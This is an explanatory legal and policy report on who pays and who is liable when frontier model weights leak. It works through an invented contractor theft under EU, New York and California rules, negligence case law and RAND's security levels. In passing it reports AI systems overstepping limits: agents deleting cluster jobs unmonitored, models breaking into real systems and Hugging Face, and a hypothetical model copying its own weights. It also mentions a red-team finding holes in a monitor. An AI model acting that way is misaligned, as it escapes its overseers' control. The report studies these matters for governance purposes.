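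A request is binding, even though it is not an accusation, and according to Mondaq each one must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This creates a separate risk for a developer whose weights leak later. If the developer had told the Commission in September that it monitored all copying of its weights, and the contractor's theft showed that it didn't, the Commission could pursue it for the false answer. If the developer was already a provider because of another model, the Commission would not have to decide whether the leaked model was on the market.

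The Commission has limited staff to check the answers. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Inspecting a developer's access controls takes different skills from testing its model, although the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit.

### The largest fine

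The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but it doesn't have to show that the leak hurt anyone. This is an easier standard to meet than the one SB 1047 set for its civil penalty.

The invented developer has revenue of $1 billion, so its largest possible fine is $30 million. The €15 million alternative is smaller at recent exchange rates. The $30 million maximum is 1.5 times the $20 million that SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation, and 30 times New York's maximum for a first violation. The maximum grows with revenue, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million for the same theft.

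The fixed amount matters for companies with little revenue, because the cap stays at €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A well-funded laboratory with no product, which New York's law would exempt from its security rules, could in principle owe the EU more than it had ever earned. It would also have the strongest case that it had never placed a model on the market and was not a provider.

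The Commission would have to treat the failure as grave to impose a $30 million fine. Weak security, skipping an evaluation, failing to report the theft and failing to notify the Commission about the model would all support a high fine. A developer that had followed the code and reported within five days could expect a much smaller one, and it might owe nothing if its security was adequate but the contractor got past it.

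The developer's fine could therefore range from nothing to $30 million, depending mostly on facts from before the theft. If the developer had used the untested model to run a service for EU customers, it was a provider that had not run the required tests, and the Commission would have a strong case. If it had only trained and evaluated its first model, it could contest the Commission's power to fine it at all. Either way, a person injured with the leaked model would have to seek compensation under product liability or national law.

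## What reasonable protection of weights means and how a failure is proved

SB 1047 would have required developers to have "reasonable" protections, and the EU's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Neither word specifies how many people may have access to the weights or which attackers a developer must be able to stop. A court or regulator considering the theft in the invented case would have to decide how good the developer's security should have been and whether better security would have stopped the contractor.

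### RAND's five security levels

People who discuss weight security mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and senior security staff at AI companies. They listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to taking over the building by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

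The report sets out five security levels, each named for the strongest attackers that a system at that level could probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Limits on who can reach sensitive files; a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
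| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except those in production use; eight independent layers |

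The contractor in the hypothetical case is an insider, so the developer needed SL3 to stop him. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could have strong passwords, encrypted files and guarded data centres and still have little protection against someone it had given access to its servers.

RAND's lists are not binding, and the report describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts behind them largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed most about the top levels, where some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

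A court therefore could not treat one missing measure as proof of carelessness. But a developer that lacked most of the SL3 measures would struggle to explain why it expected to stop an insider. Strong protection in one area would not help much if another were weak, because a thief needs only one route. If the developer guarded its main servers well but left a second copy of the weights on a weaker one, the weights were only as safe as that copy.

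Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts access to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the contractor was one of 300 people with access, the state and the developer could each find an expert to support its position.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun to write a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They argue that AI data centres need security rules that suit their particular work, preserve productivity and can change over time. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still describes protecting weights against the strongest adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

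### The protection developers claim to have

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists weight security as a common element. The policies differ in which attackers they cover.

Anthropic gives one of the more detailed accounts of how it protects weights. It activated its ASL-3 protections for relevant models in May 2025. The security measures are meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and the company's own employees, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They also cover state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques.

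Anthropic does not claim to protect its weights against state attackers who use new methods or against "sophisticated insiders". According to rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them. In the October update of its safety roadmap, Anthropic writes that its goal is to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It aims to complete a large programme of security improvements by July 2027.

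Outside estimates of AI developers' security vary. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. AI Lab Watch, which criticizes developers' safety plans, judged OpenAI's published measures to be SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommends between SL2 and SL4 depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch saw no reason to believe its plans were credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public commitments on security.

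These ratings are weak evidence of how secure any one company is, because outsiders mostly work from what the companies publish. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how fast data can leave. But the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not reveal which six, according to rud.is. Hiding weaknesses from thieves may be justified, but the redactions also keep outsiders from judging how well the controls work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Anthropic at only 10 percent for setting measurable containment targets. A vague target is also hard to violate, which matters under New York's law.

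Several lapses came to light in 2026, though none is known to have exposed weights. In April, contractors at outside vendors gained access to Anthropic models they were not supposed to use. This was probably the same episode as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because another company had misconfigured a test environment.

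Both lapses involved outside firms, and RAND's SL3 calls for a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. Earlier lapses can also be evidence that a developer should have foreseen a later one. If the hypothetical developer had already caught one contractor misusing its systems, it could hardly claim it had no reason to expect another to do so.

### Industry custom

In American negligence law, what other companies do is evidence of reasonable care, but a company that follows common practice can still be negligent. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. They had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned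 that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

SB 1047's care factors include a comparison with other developers. Under *T.J. Hooper*, that comparison helps the state or an injured person more than it helps the developer. If most frontier companies required two people to approve access to weights and the hypothetical developer did not, that would be strong evidence of carelessness. If no company required it, the developer could still lose, because the precaution is cheap next to a $200 million training run and RAND had recommended something similar in 2024.

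Carelessness is harder to prove when the attackers are state-backed. A developer could not escape liability merely by showing that its rivals were equally exposed. But the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could have bought a radio, while RAND found in 2024 that nobody could yet build a system that met SL5, its highest security level. A court is therefore unlikely to call a developer careless for not having one.

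The main dispute would probably be over SL4, where many of the measures are available but slow down the company's work. What counts as practical can change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some of its models in isolation soon. Once one company successfully isolates its models, its competitors will find it harder to argue that isolation is impractical.

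### Which leaks point to carelessness

Suppose an employee leaves the weights in a storage folder that the developer controls and anyone on the internet can download from. American courts can infer carelessness from the kind of accident that rarely happens without it, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). The developer could still offer an explanation, but the leak alone would nearly prove the case against it.

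A theft by an elite state hacking unit is much weaker evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A developer could run a good SL3 programme and still lose its weights to such a unit through no fault of its own.

The attacker's identity doesn't settle whether the weights were reasonably protected, though, because skilled hackers can also use easy routes. RAND judged only eight of its 38 attack routes to be feasible for leading state hackers but not for anyone weaker. It also describes the breach of LastPass, a password storage company, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. If state hackers had taken weights by such a route,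 the developer could not blame the theft on their skill. An investigator therefore has to find out how the attackers got in as well as who they were.

The contractor falls between these extremes. If he needed a colleague's approval to copy the weights and forged it, the developer has a decent defence. If he could copy them alone and no alarm went off, the theft took no special skill. Under a policy like Anthropic's, which covers employees but excludes "sophisticated insiders", the parties would argue over whether he was sophisticated. The developer would have an incentive to say he was, so a court should look at the safeguards he had to overcome.

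The failure must also have caused the leak. If a developer did not train its staff to spot fraudulent emails, it was at fault, but that did not cause a leak by a contractor who already had a login.

### Who has to prove it

In an ordinary American negligence suit, the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless, even though the developer holds almost all the evidence. Lawyers can demand the developer's documents once a suit has begun, but not records it never made.

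The EU's highest court took a different approach to stolen personal data. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and that data on more than 6 million people was on the internet. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared criminals would use her data to blackmail or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was deficient.

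In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a hack does not by itself show that security was inadequate under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", which means reducing the risk of a breach, not eliminating it. The law also lets the holder of the data demonstrate that it complied, which would be impossible if every breach were conclusive proof against it.

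But the judges put the burden of proof on the holder, so the agency had to show that its security was appropriate. The court reasoned that people's right to compensation would lose much of its effect if they had to prove what happened inside somebody else's computer system. Bearing the burden of proof also gives holders a reason to take security seriously beforehand.

National courts must examine the substance of an organization's security measures. They first identify the risks, including how likely and how severe a breach would be, then check whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. They must consider how the organization applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, not only what it planned. A court does not always need an expert's report and cannot treat one as automatically sufficient.

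The CJEU rejected the agency's argument that an attack by outsiders was enough to clear it of liability. The holder escapes liability if it proves that any failure of its own did not cause the harm. The court also held that fear of misuse can itself count as damage, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023).

*A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a law journal note, calls this the first judgment to deal specifically with the GDPR's security rules. The judgment does not govern AI weights directly, but its reasoning that a hack is not proof of bad security should carry over easily to the AI Act, because "adequate" protection does not have to be perfect.

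Who bears the burden of proof is less certain. The judges relied on an explicit GDPR rule that the holder must be able to demonstrate compliance. The AI Act similarly requires a developer that hasn't signed the EU's code of practice to show compliance in some other way. But to fine a developer, the European Commission would normally have to prove the violation itself.

Under the CJEU's rule, a company without records may lose because it can't prove that its security was good. In an American court, the lack of records may help the company. Judges there can penalize a company for destroying evidence that it should have kept for a lawsuit, but that penalty doesn't apply if the company never logged access in the first place.

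### Access logs

An investigator would first want a record of who accessed the weights, when, from which machine, and what they did. RAND includes an access log even at SL1. By SL2 it expects a company to log every sensitive interaction, and SL4 adds hardware protection for the logs, since an intruder who can edit the log can erase evidence of the theft. The log must also identify individuals, because if the contractor shared an account with five colleagues, the log would show only that one of the six copied the files.

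Developers' records have gaps. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which AI agents working for an employee deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the agents, and found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this. If a model copied its own weights during such a gap, the company might be unable to find out how.

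Anthropic plans to establish central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for threats from insiders, both human and AI. These records would help an investigator, but the developer would still control them. A developer suspected of staging a leak could falsify its log to blame an intruder, so a copy held by an outside firm would be more convincing.

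Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked which period, models and types of test the review covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. An investigator looking into a weight leak would face the same problem of relying on a company's own review.

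Outside tests done before a leak can help either side. The CJEU suggested that a recent review by an independent authority could make an expert's report unnecessary. But a test can also prove that a company knew about a weakness. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them. If somebody later exploited a vulnerability that a developer had known about and left open, the test report would be among the strongest evidence against the developer.

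### The list of copies

The investigator also needs to know how many copies of the weights existed and where they were. A developer may have saved versions from different stages of training, backups, and compressed versions that run faster, and outside testers or cloud companies may have copies too. Without a list of these copies, such as the register that the EU's code requires, nobody can rule out a forgotten copy, and the developer could not show that the thief got past its best security.

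The number of copies of the weights also matters in assessing fault. RAND considers moving every copy onto a few monitored systems critical at SL2, because many other controls depend on it. A company that can't list its copies probably hasn't done this.

### Matching a leaked file to its source

The simplest test uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code. If the hash of the leaked file matches the one the developer recorded for a particular version, the file is almost certainly an exact copy of that version. This shows which version leaked, but not from where, because every exact copy has the same hash.

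A developer can make each copy of the weights slightly different to trace the source of a leak, for example with a watermark like the one in Mistral's leaked model. These marks work only if the developer adds them before the leak, and a thief may damage them by retraining or compressing the model.

Changing the file changes its hash, so investigators would have to compare the weights directly. Two models trained separately will normally have very different weights, even if they give similar answers. Similar answers alone are weaker evidence of copying, because a rival can get them through distillation.

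Anthropic has built a prototype to verify its own systems by checking whether its service's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It would not show where someone else's copy of the weights came from.

All these comparisons require something from the original. When burner22 claimed to have Anthropic's unreleased model, Anthropic could have compared the uploaded file with its own, but outsiders could not. A regulator could collect hashes from developers before any leak. A hash reveals nothing useful about the model, and the regulator could then confirm a leak without relying on the developer's word if nobody had altered the files.

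### The time before discovery

A thief who posts the weights on a file-sharing network reveals the theft, but a government that steals them for its own use has good reason to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that most advanced state-style intrusions go undiscovered for years, and that security officials say most of the largest state operations never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence that none had happened.

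Even a quick response may come late. Anthropic cut off the vendor contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reporting deadlines in New York and the EU start when a company discovers or reasonably suspects an incident, so one that rarely checks its systems also has less to report.

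The time a theft took can be evidence of whether the developer protected the weights reasonably. RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes of storage. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days. The developer would have to explain why nobody noticed for three weeks if the contractor copied the weights that slowly, or why its systems allowed data to leave so fast if he took them in a few minutes.

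An investigator also needs to date the theft to know which rules applied. If the contractor copied the weights in December 2026 and the developer found out in March 2027, New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force when he took them. The date would also show whether the developer was already using the untested model, and so whether its tests were overdue under the EU's rules. A company that deletes its access logs after 90 days might no longer be able to establish when the theft happened.

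## Who pays for harm done with leaked weights

Fines under New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act go to governments. Neither law compensates people harmed by a leaked model, so they have to sue under older, more general law. In the hypothetical case, the leak hasn't hurt anyone yet. Suppose a stranger now downloads the weights and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result.

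The patient's family could sue the stranger and the contractor, but they may never find the stranger, and the contractor is unlikely to have enough money. The developer could afford more, but courts rarely treat a theft by someone a company hired as the company's own act, so the family would have to show that the developer itself was at fault, usually through a negligence claim.

To win a negligence claim, the family would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a real loss. The death establishes the loss, so the dispute would be over duty, breach and causation.

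### A laboratory's duty to strangers

American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, and the developer would begin its defense with that rule. The family's best answer is a case about the 2001 anthrax letters.

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to people in Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Boca Raton, inhaled the anthrax and died. His widow, Maureen, sued the United States and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the strain came from the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and that the Army had failed to secure its anthrax although samples had been missing since 1992. She accused Battelle of hiring people without background checks and failing to monitor those with access to the anthrax. Her complaint did not describe how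 the government was connected to whoever took the anthrax or whoever mailed it.

The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal. Mrs Stevens answered that her complaint was about the laboratories' own conduct. A federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether state law recognized such a duty, and in October 2008 four of the five justices who took part held that it did. Justice Anstead (2008), in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc*, wrote that a laboratory handling ultrahazardous materials owes the public reasonable care to prevent their "unauthorized interception and dissemination".

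The court relied on a Florida rule that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others must act carefully, and that "as the risk grows greater, so does the duty". It treated poor security as careless conduct rather than a mere failure to help, for which the law seldom holds people liable. Courts similarly treat a train driver who doesn't blow the whistle as driving carelessly, even though in one sense he has done nothing. A laboratory that leaves its anthrax unguarded is likewise doing dangerous work carelessly. The court added that people can hardly protect themselves once such a substance has escaped.

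Most of this reasoning carries over to a frontier model. The developer chose to train and store it, and the patient had no way to guard against the leak. The laboratories' duty came from handling the anthrax, so the patient's family would not have to argue that the developer had "released" or "deployed" anything.

The weak point in the family's argument is the comparison with anthrax. Everyone agrees that anthrax is deadly, but the developer has not tested its model and would deny that it is ultrahazardous. The family could reply by citing the industry's own warnings about frontier models and the special laws that California and New York passed for them.

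In *Stevens*, the court decided only that a duty existed, and it assumed for that purpose that the widow's allegations were true. The decision binds only Florida's courts. Justice Wells dissented and would have applied the rules on ultrahazardous activities, which in his view protect only people whom the operator should recognize as likely to be hurt, not the general public.

Courts in Florida and elsewhere have refused to recognize a duty in gun cases. In *Grunow v. Valor Corporation of Florida* (Polen 2005), a Florida appeals court ruled that a distributor owed no duty of care to a teacher whom a student shot, even though a jury had found for the teacher's widow. New York's highest court reached a similar result for gun makers in 2001. Those companies had sold their guns lawfully, and a broad duty would have burdened a legal trade. Nobody has a comparable interest in storing weights carelessly,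 which gives the family a good reason to prefer *Stevens*.

No court decided whether better security would have saved Robert Stevens. The United States (2011) asked the trial court that July to end the case, arguing that its conduct had not in fact caused the death and that federal law bars claims against the government that arise from assault or battery. The government settled later that year for $2.5 million. The FBI had by then concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Fort Detrick laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender was an insider with permission to handle the material, just as the contractor had permission to be on the servers.

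### Whether the criminal's choice breaks the chain

The developer would next argue that the stranger's choice to attack the hospital, not the leak, caused the death. Lawyers call this a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) anticipates the same defence when a user "jailbreaks" a model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards). The invented case involves two criminal choices, the contractor's and the stranger's.

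American courts have disagreed for decades about a similar question, whether a car's owner is liable when a driver leaves the keys in it and a thief takes it and runs somebody over. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held a truck's owner responsible because a local traffic rule required drivers to lock parked vehicles. The victim lost in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), where California's Supreme Court reasoned that the owner had at most made a theft more likely and had no reason to think the thief would be a bad driver. In 1977, Florida's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the car-rental company Avis because theft was foreseeable where the company had left the car.

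The most useful of these cases for the family is *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), in which a construction crew left a bulldozer unlocked overnight on high ground in San Diego. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and abandoned it. The bulldozer crossed a freeway and went through a house, injuring the people inside. A year after *Richards*, California's Supreme Court held that the crew's employer had a duty to secure the machine, because it could do enormous damage in the hands of people unable to control it. If the family can prove that a frontier model is dangerous, the model is closer to the bulldozer than to the car.

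These cases are less helpful on the question of motive, because car thieves and drunken joyriders usually hurt people by accident, while the stranger meant to attack the hospital. Courts are more reluctant to blame a supplier for deliberate mass violence. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the makers of the fertilizer used in the Oklahoma City bomb, ruling that they could not have foreseen the crime.

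Foreseeability would probably decide this question too. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to let a third party's misuse defeat a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and many AI companies warn of serious misuse. A developer that has published a report on the danger of insiders stealing its weights can hardly argue that such a theft was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues also describe foreseeability as a flexible concept that judges sometimes use to refuse claims they think unfair or undesirable.

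A jury that accepts the claim may still have to divide the blame. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, a New York jury put 68 percent of the fault on the Port Authority and 32 percent on the bombers. The Port Authority, a public body, owned the building and had disregarded warnings about its car park. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private developer would lack. Some states make a careless defendant pay only its own share of the damages, and others can make it pay everything when the criminal cannot.

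### What the family would have to prove

The family must also show that the developer's security fell below a reasonable standard, and in an American court they would bear the burden of proof. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, if the statute exists to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred. So although the family could not sue under the RAISE Act, they might use a violation of it as evidence. However, the Act mostly requires a developer to follow its own framework, and a court may give less weight to a developer breaking its own commitments than to one breaking a rule set by law. A developer that had followed its framework would not automatically win either, since courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

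Cause may be harder to prove than fault. The family would need evidence that the attacker used this model, but he ran it on his own computer, so the developer has no logs of what he asked. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model was involved. The family would also have to show that the attacker could not have done the same harm with another tool. That gets harder over time as equally capable models become available for anyone to download lawfully.

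The strength of a claim also depends on the kind of loss. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage, so the family's claim is stronger than that of a bank customer whose account the stranger emptied. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Because the proposal concerns a model's misconduct, it would fit a leak poorly if the model only followed a thief's instructions.

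Finally, a company cannot pay more than it has. If the leaked model had helped somebody start an epidemic, a developer with $1 billion of annual revenue could compensate only a fraction of the victims. LawAI, a research institute, says liability handles some things badly, including harms so large that no court could enforce an award for them.

### Why product liability fits badly

If the family could sue the developer as the maker of a defective product, they might not need to prove carelessness. In the United States, however, this kind of liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and the developer had done neither. Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, told Rhode Island legislators that this liability would not even cover AI systems that companies offer free to the public or as a service. Most courts that have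 considered the question also do not treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, although van der Merwe and colleagues note that there are few decisions.

Product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, explained that the rule comes closest to liability without fault when one item leaves the factory different from its design, like a cracked bottle. That rarely happens with software, because every copy is the same. Without such a defect, the injured person usually has to show that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which resembles proving negligence.

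Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the public benefit of a free model doesn't excuse its developer from taking due care under negligence law. By the same reasoning, the developer of a leaked model could not avoid liability just by arguing that it earned nothing from the model.

In Europe the obstacle is explicit. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, a producer escapes liability if it proves that it did not put the product into circulation. In the leading case, *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital preparing a kidney for transplant flushed it with a defective fluid from another hospital's pharmacy, which ruined the kidney. The county that ran both hospitals argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because the fluid had never left its control.

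The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument, holding that using the fluid to treat a patient was enough. It read the exemption narrowly, as mainly covering cases where someone other than the producer caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. The contractor did this with the weights, so even a narrow exemption protects the developer.

The new Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but keeps a version of the exemption. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of business. A developer that had only trained and evaluated its model would probably be exempt, but one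 that had already used the model in the EU to run a service for customers might not be.

The new directive helps victims more if the weights leak after launch. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect a product's safety when deciding whether it is defective. The developer could still argue that it never supplied the stolen copy to anyone and that the thief created the defect by removing the refusals. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the family might have a case but the hospital would not.

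### Liability without fault

American courts already impose strict liability for activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. In 1973 burglars broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage, Alaska, and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment* (1978) Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the site were liable no matter how careful they had been. The court held that the burglars' crime did not relieve the companies of liability, because it is not extraordinary for thieves to destroy a building to conceal a theft.

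Weil's main argument for extending strict liability to AI is that courts deciding negligence cases examine too few of the defendant's choices. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he should have driven a smaller car. After a leak, a court would similarly ask whether the developer had required a second person to approve copies of the weights, but probably not whether anyone should have trained such a model before knowing how to protect it from the best attackers. RAND found in 2024 that nobody could yet provide that protection, so if an elite government unit stole the weights from a careful developer, negligence law would leave the victims to bear the loss.

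In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disputes the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that liability should play a lesser role than regulation. They disagree about whether the law can rely mainly on making developers pay for harm or must prescribe precautions in advance.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, made a related proposal in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He compares advanced models to dynamite and nuclear waste, which remain dangerous even when everyone takes care. He admits that courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous-activity doctrine for activities that threaten physical injury or damage, so stolen data might not qualify. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable. Joint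 liability would do little for the hospital patient, because the host and the user of a leaked copy may be the same person, whom no one can trace.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) starts from the rule that the owner of a nuclear power plant pays for any damage it causes, regardless of fault. It proposes a milder version for developers that publish a frontier model's weights or fail to secure them "against external or internal attackers". The contractor is an internal attacker. These developers would pay for damage above a set number of casualties or sum of money, whoever caused it. It is less clear whether a developer would pay if a thief defeated its excellent security, since "fail to keep them secure" could mean carelessness or any theft.

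The strongest legal objection is that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they also typically stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object's maker once the object has left its control. The Alaskan explosives were still in storage when they went off, whereas the stranger used his copy of the model on his own machine, months later or miles away from the developer. A court would have to extend the doctrine first to software and then to software that somebody had taken.

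Industry groups object on grounds of fairness. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, opposed an Illinois chatbot bill, arguing that nobody can fully predict what an AI system will produce and that fraud and negligence laws already deal with bad actors. The first argument is weaker for leaks, because a developer can predict that somebody will want to steal valuable weights even if it can't predict the model's answers.

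*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would go further and protect developers in an approved private oversight scheme from tort claims over misuse by users. Developers would remain liable for their own use of their models, and the paper's example is a model that escapes from the company's systems and harms outsiders. The contractor's theft falls between the two. If a stranger running stolen weights counts as a user, the developer would be protected, although it never accepted him as a customer and could not ban him.

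### The state bills

Legislators in New York and Rhode Island have proposed strict liability, but not for the harm the family suffered. Alex Bores introduced New York's Assembly Bill 8833 in June 2025. The New York State Assembly's *A08833 Summary* lists no matching Senate bill. Bores's bill went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

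The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) would make developers of models above SB 1047's thresholds liable for injuries to non-users, "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". This applies only if the model does something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. But the bill excludes conduct that the user, or anyone who modified the model, intended or could reasonably have anticipated. The stranger intended to attack the hospital, so the developer would owe nothing under the bill.

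The bill does not mention theft, but it might unintentionally cover some harm from stolen copies. It defines the developer as whoever first trained the model, whether or not they sold or released it. If someone downloaded the leaked weights and asked for something harmless, and the model hacked a hospital without being asked, the developer could be strictly liable. The developer would argue that anyone who runs a stolen, untested model can reasonably anticipate trouble.

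The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), House Bill 8052, has a similar structure. It applies to models of any size, covers users as well as bystanders, and excludes harm that a user or modifier intended or caused through negligence. It also counts anyone who retrains a model as a developer, so a stranger who retrained the leaked copy to remove its refusals would take on liability, though he would have to be identified before anyone could hold him to it.

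The Rhode Island bill could even weaken a claim over a leak. It gives developers an "absolute defense", including against liability under existing law, when the model did as well as a careful human would have at the same task, or when it merely performed worse than its user expected. Suppose a clinic unknowingly used a leaked copy whose poor advice injured a patient. The developer might use this defence to defeat a claim that it stored the weights carelessly, although the quality of the advice has nothing to do with how well it guarded them.

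The omission of deliberate misuse is intentional. Weil testified that the 2025 version would not increase developers' liability when users misuse a model, and its sponsors told What's Up Newp, a local news site, that they were concerned with accidental harm. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) still opposed the 2026 bill, arguing that a model's original developer has little visibility or control over how others use it. The developer has even less over a leaked copy, though it did control the weights until the theft. A House committee held the bill for further study on 26 March, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

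California's SB 813 has become law in a much weaker form than its author first proposed. The 2025 draft offered a "certification shield", which the law firm Pillsbury described as a defence against certain civil claims for developers whose systems had passed review by an approved private body. The shield might have protected a certified developer after a leak, even if the certifier had never examined the developer's security.

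Governor Newsom signed a version without the shield on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set up a system for recognizing independent AI auditors by 1 January 2028, but developers don't have to use these auditors. In a suit over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of a model, an audit that follows the recognized standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A developer cannot be liable solely because it missed one of those standards. The law doesn't mention storage alongside development, modification, and use, though a court could treat storing a model as part of developing it. It doesn't create liability for stolen models or protect developers from it.

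Some companies want more protection from liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI testified in support of the bill and called for a single federal framework to replace a patchwork of state rules.

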